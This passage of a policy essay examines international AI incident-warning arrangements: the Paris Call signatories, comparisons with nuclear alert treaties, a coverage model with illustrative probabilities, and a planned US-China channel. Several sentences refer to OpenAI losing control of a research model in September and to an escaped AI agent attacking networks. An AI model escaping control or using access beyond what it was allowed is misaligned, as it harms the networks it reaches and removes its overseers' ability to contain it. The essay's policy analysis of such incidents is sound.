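The second route is to begin with whoever is willing. On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration without legal force. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society signatories. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI of Japan. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which would explain the added states but not the missing company. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

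The signatories argue that advanced models cross borders and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They call rapid alert systems "essential to prevent cascading systemic risks". Their promises are modest. They recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text contains no deadline, contact point or duty to notify anybody. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth.

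The Paris signatories are not yet a club like ECURIE, because they have no definite obligations to each other. The published texts even differ on whether verification is urgent. Canada's version calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to that list.

Two parts of the declaration are nevertheless more ambitious than the nuclear texts. The information to be shared includes "AI control incidents" and "material precursor signals of serious harm", so the signatories have near misses in mind. A duty with that wording would cover OpenAI's September incident, even if it had caused no damage.

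Companies also signed the Paris Call alongside governments. No reactor operator is a party to the Convention, and France learns of a Soviet or Russian accident only if the government in Moscow reports it or detectors pick up the radiation. Under the Paris Call, OpenAI could tell the French government about an incident without waiting for the US government. The declaration also promises secure channels for employees to raise concerns, which is about the closest equivalent to a radiation detector that anyone has proposed for a secretive laboratory.

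The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects national AI institutes. It began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States but not China. The Paris Call declaration gives it the task of making methods of testing models more comparable. This could indirectly help with warnings, because institutes that have tested the same models could agree on what counts as an abnormal event, as Swedish and Finnish regulators could for reactors. But the institutes are research bodies, and staffing an overnight contact desk would be new to most of them.

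#### The coverage test

The usefulness of such a club without the United States and China would depend on how much of the risk its members account for. The illustrative chances of a timely warning used earlier were 0.9 from a club member, 0.5 from a state bound only by a universal treaty and 0.2 from a state with no duty. With those values, the club's members would have to account for more than about 43% of the risk for the club to do better than the treaty alone.

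Nobody has measured how AI risk is divided among countries. The first row shows the results if the nine states together held a tenth of it. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Assumptions | Club alone | Treaty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine states with a tenth of the risk | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| The companies' promises count too, and the signatories hold half the risk | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
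| A tenth of the risk, but 30% of outside incidents hit a member first | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Under the first assumption, the club adds very little, because even a strong duty to report is of little use among states with few incidents to report.

The second row is the best case for the French approach because it treats an American company's promise as if it were a state's duty. That assumption is generous, since a company can withdraw its promise at any time and its government may not want it to share details abroad. If a promise gave less than a 0.8 chance of a timely warning, the club would again do worse than the treaty alone. Google and Meta have made no such promise, and neither has any Chinese developer.

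In the third row, the members are victims instead of sources, as Sweden was in 1986. If a faulty agent first causes harm at a Dutch port or a Canadian hospital, members that are still safe would be warned under a club rule like ECURIE's duty to report abnormal radioactivity from abroad. The club would not need cooperation from Washington or Beijing. However, the warning would go out only after someone had been harmed, and software can spread to the other members much faster than the Chernobyl cloud, which took two days to reach Sweden.

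France, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway already have offices that exchange nuclear warnings at any hour, so they know how to write the missing clauses. Downs and colleagues also recommended starting with a few committed states for pollution treaties. This strategy works best when the founders' own behaviour makes a difference from the beginning. But most of the AI incidents the founders want to hear about happen in states outside the group, and the founders have no obvious way to make those states join.

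### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have begun talking about AI incident notification. On Sunday 20 September 2026, the day OpenAI's pause began, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out export controls on computer chips, and Beijing did not at first say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

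Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced afterwards that they had agreed on a channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council on one for "AI incidents". "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two terms probably mean the same thing. A lawyer who wanted to avoid sending a message could still argue that an ordinary hacking agent was not a superintelligence.

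In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) reports that the two sides also planned an AI dialogue for November and a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. On 10 November, Bessent said that the channel was for rapid warnings about serious incidents and that the dialogue would cover the assessment of advanced models before release (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)).

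A week later, most of the details were still missing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said that each side should *be able* to send a prompt warning about its own models, which describes a channel for warnings but no obligation to use it.

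Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy institute, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The nuclear record gives this some support. Slovenian officials would probably not have sent a real warning on a drill form in 2008 if they had used the system regularly. There is less evidence that the habit survives hostility, because little is public about how the agreements with Russia have worked since 2022.

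A direct channel still has advantages. Two governments can agree on its terms more easily than 190, and a false alarm leads only to an uncomfortable conversation if they keep it out of the news. Each could also use the channel to explain that an AI agent attacking the other's networks had escaped and was not acting on orders. For two nuclear-armed rivals, that explanation may matter more than any technical detail in the message. The other side would have to believe it, and governments are more likely to believe an office they have dealt with before, including about small incidents that turned out as described.

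The same rivalry makes honest reports unlikely in the cases that matter most. Beijing would have learned from a warning on 20 September that America's best-known AI company had lost control of a research model, and perhaps something about what that model could do. An official in Washington could easily have decided that limited internet access was not "serious". Moscow was similarly cautious in 1987, when it did not commit to notifying Finland of its own accidents at a lower threshold than the Convention's. If the United States and China publish a notification threshold, their first will probably be high.

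The channel would also connect only two countries. Even if the United States and China held 80% of the world's AI risk and always warned each other, a government outside the channel would be no more likely to hear about an incident than before. With the values used above, Brazil's chance of a timely warning would stay at 0.2. The Nordic radiation authorities dealt with this by agreeing to pass on what each learns from its bilateral contacts. The Soviet bloc's 1984 criteria forbade members to publish the information they received. Neither the United States nor China has said publicly which of these rules the channel will follow.
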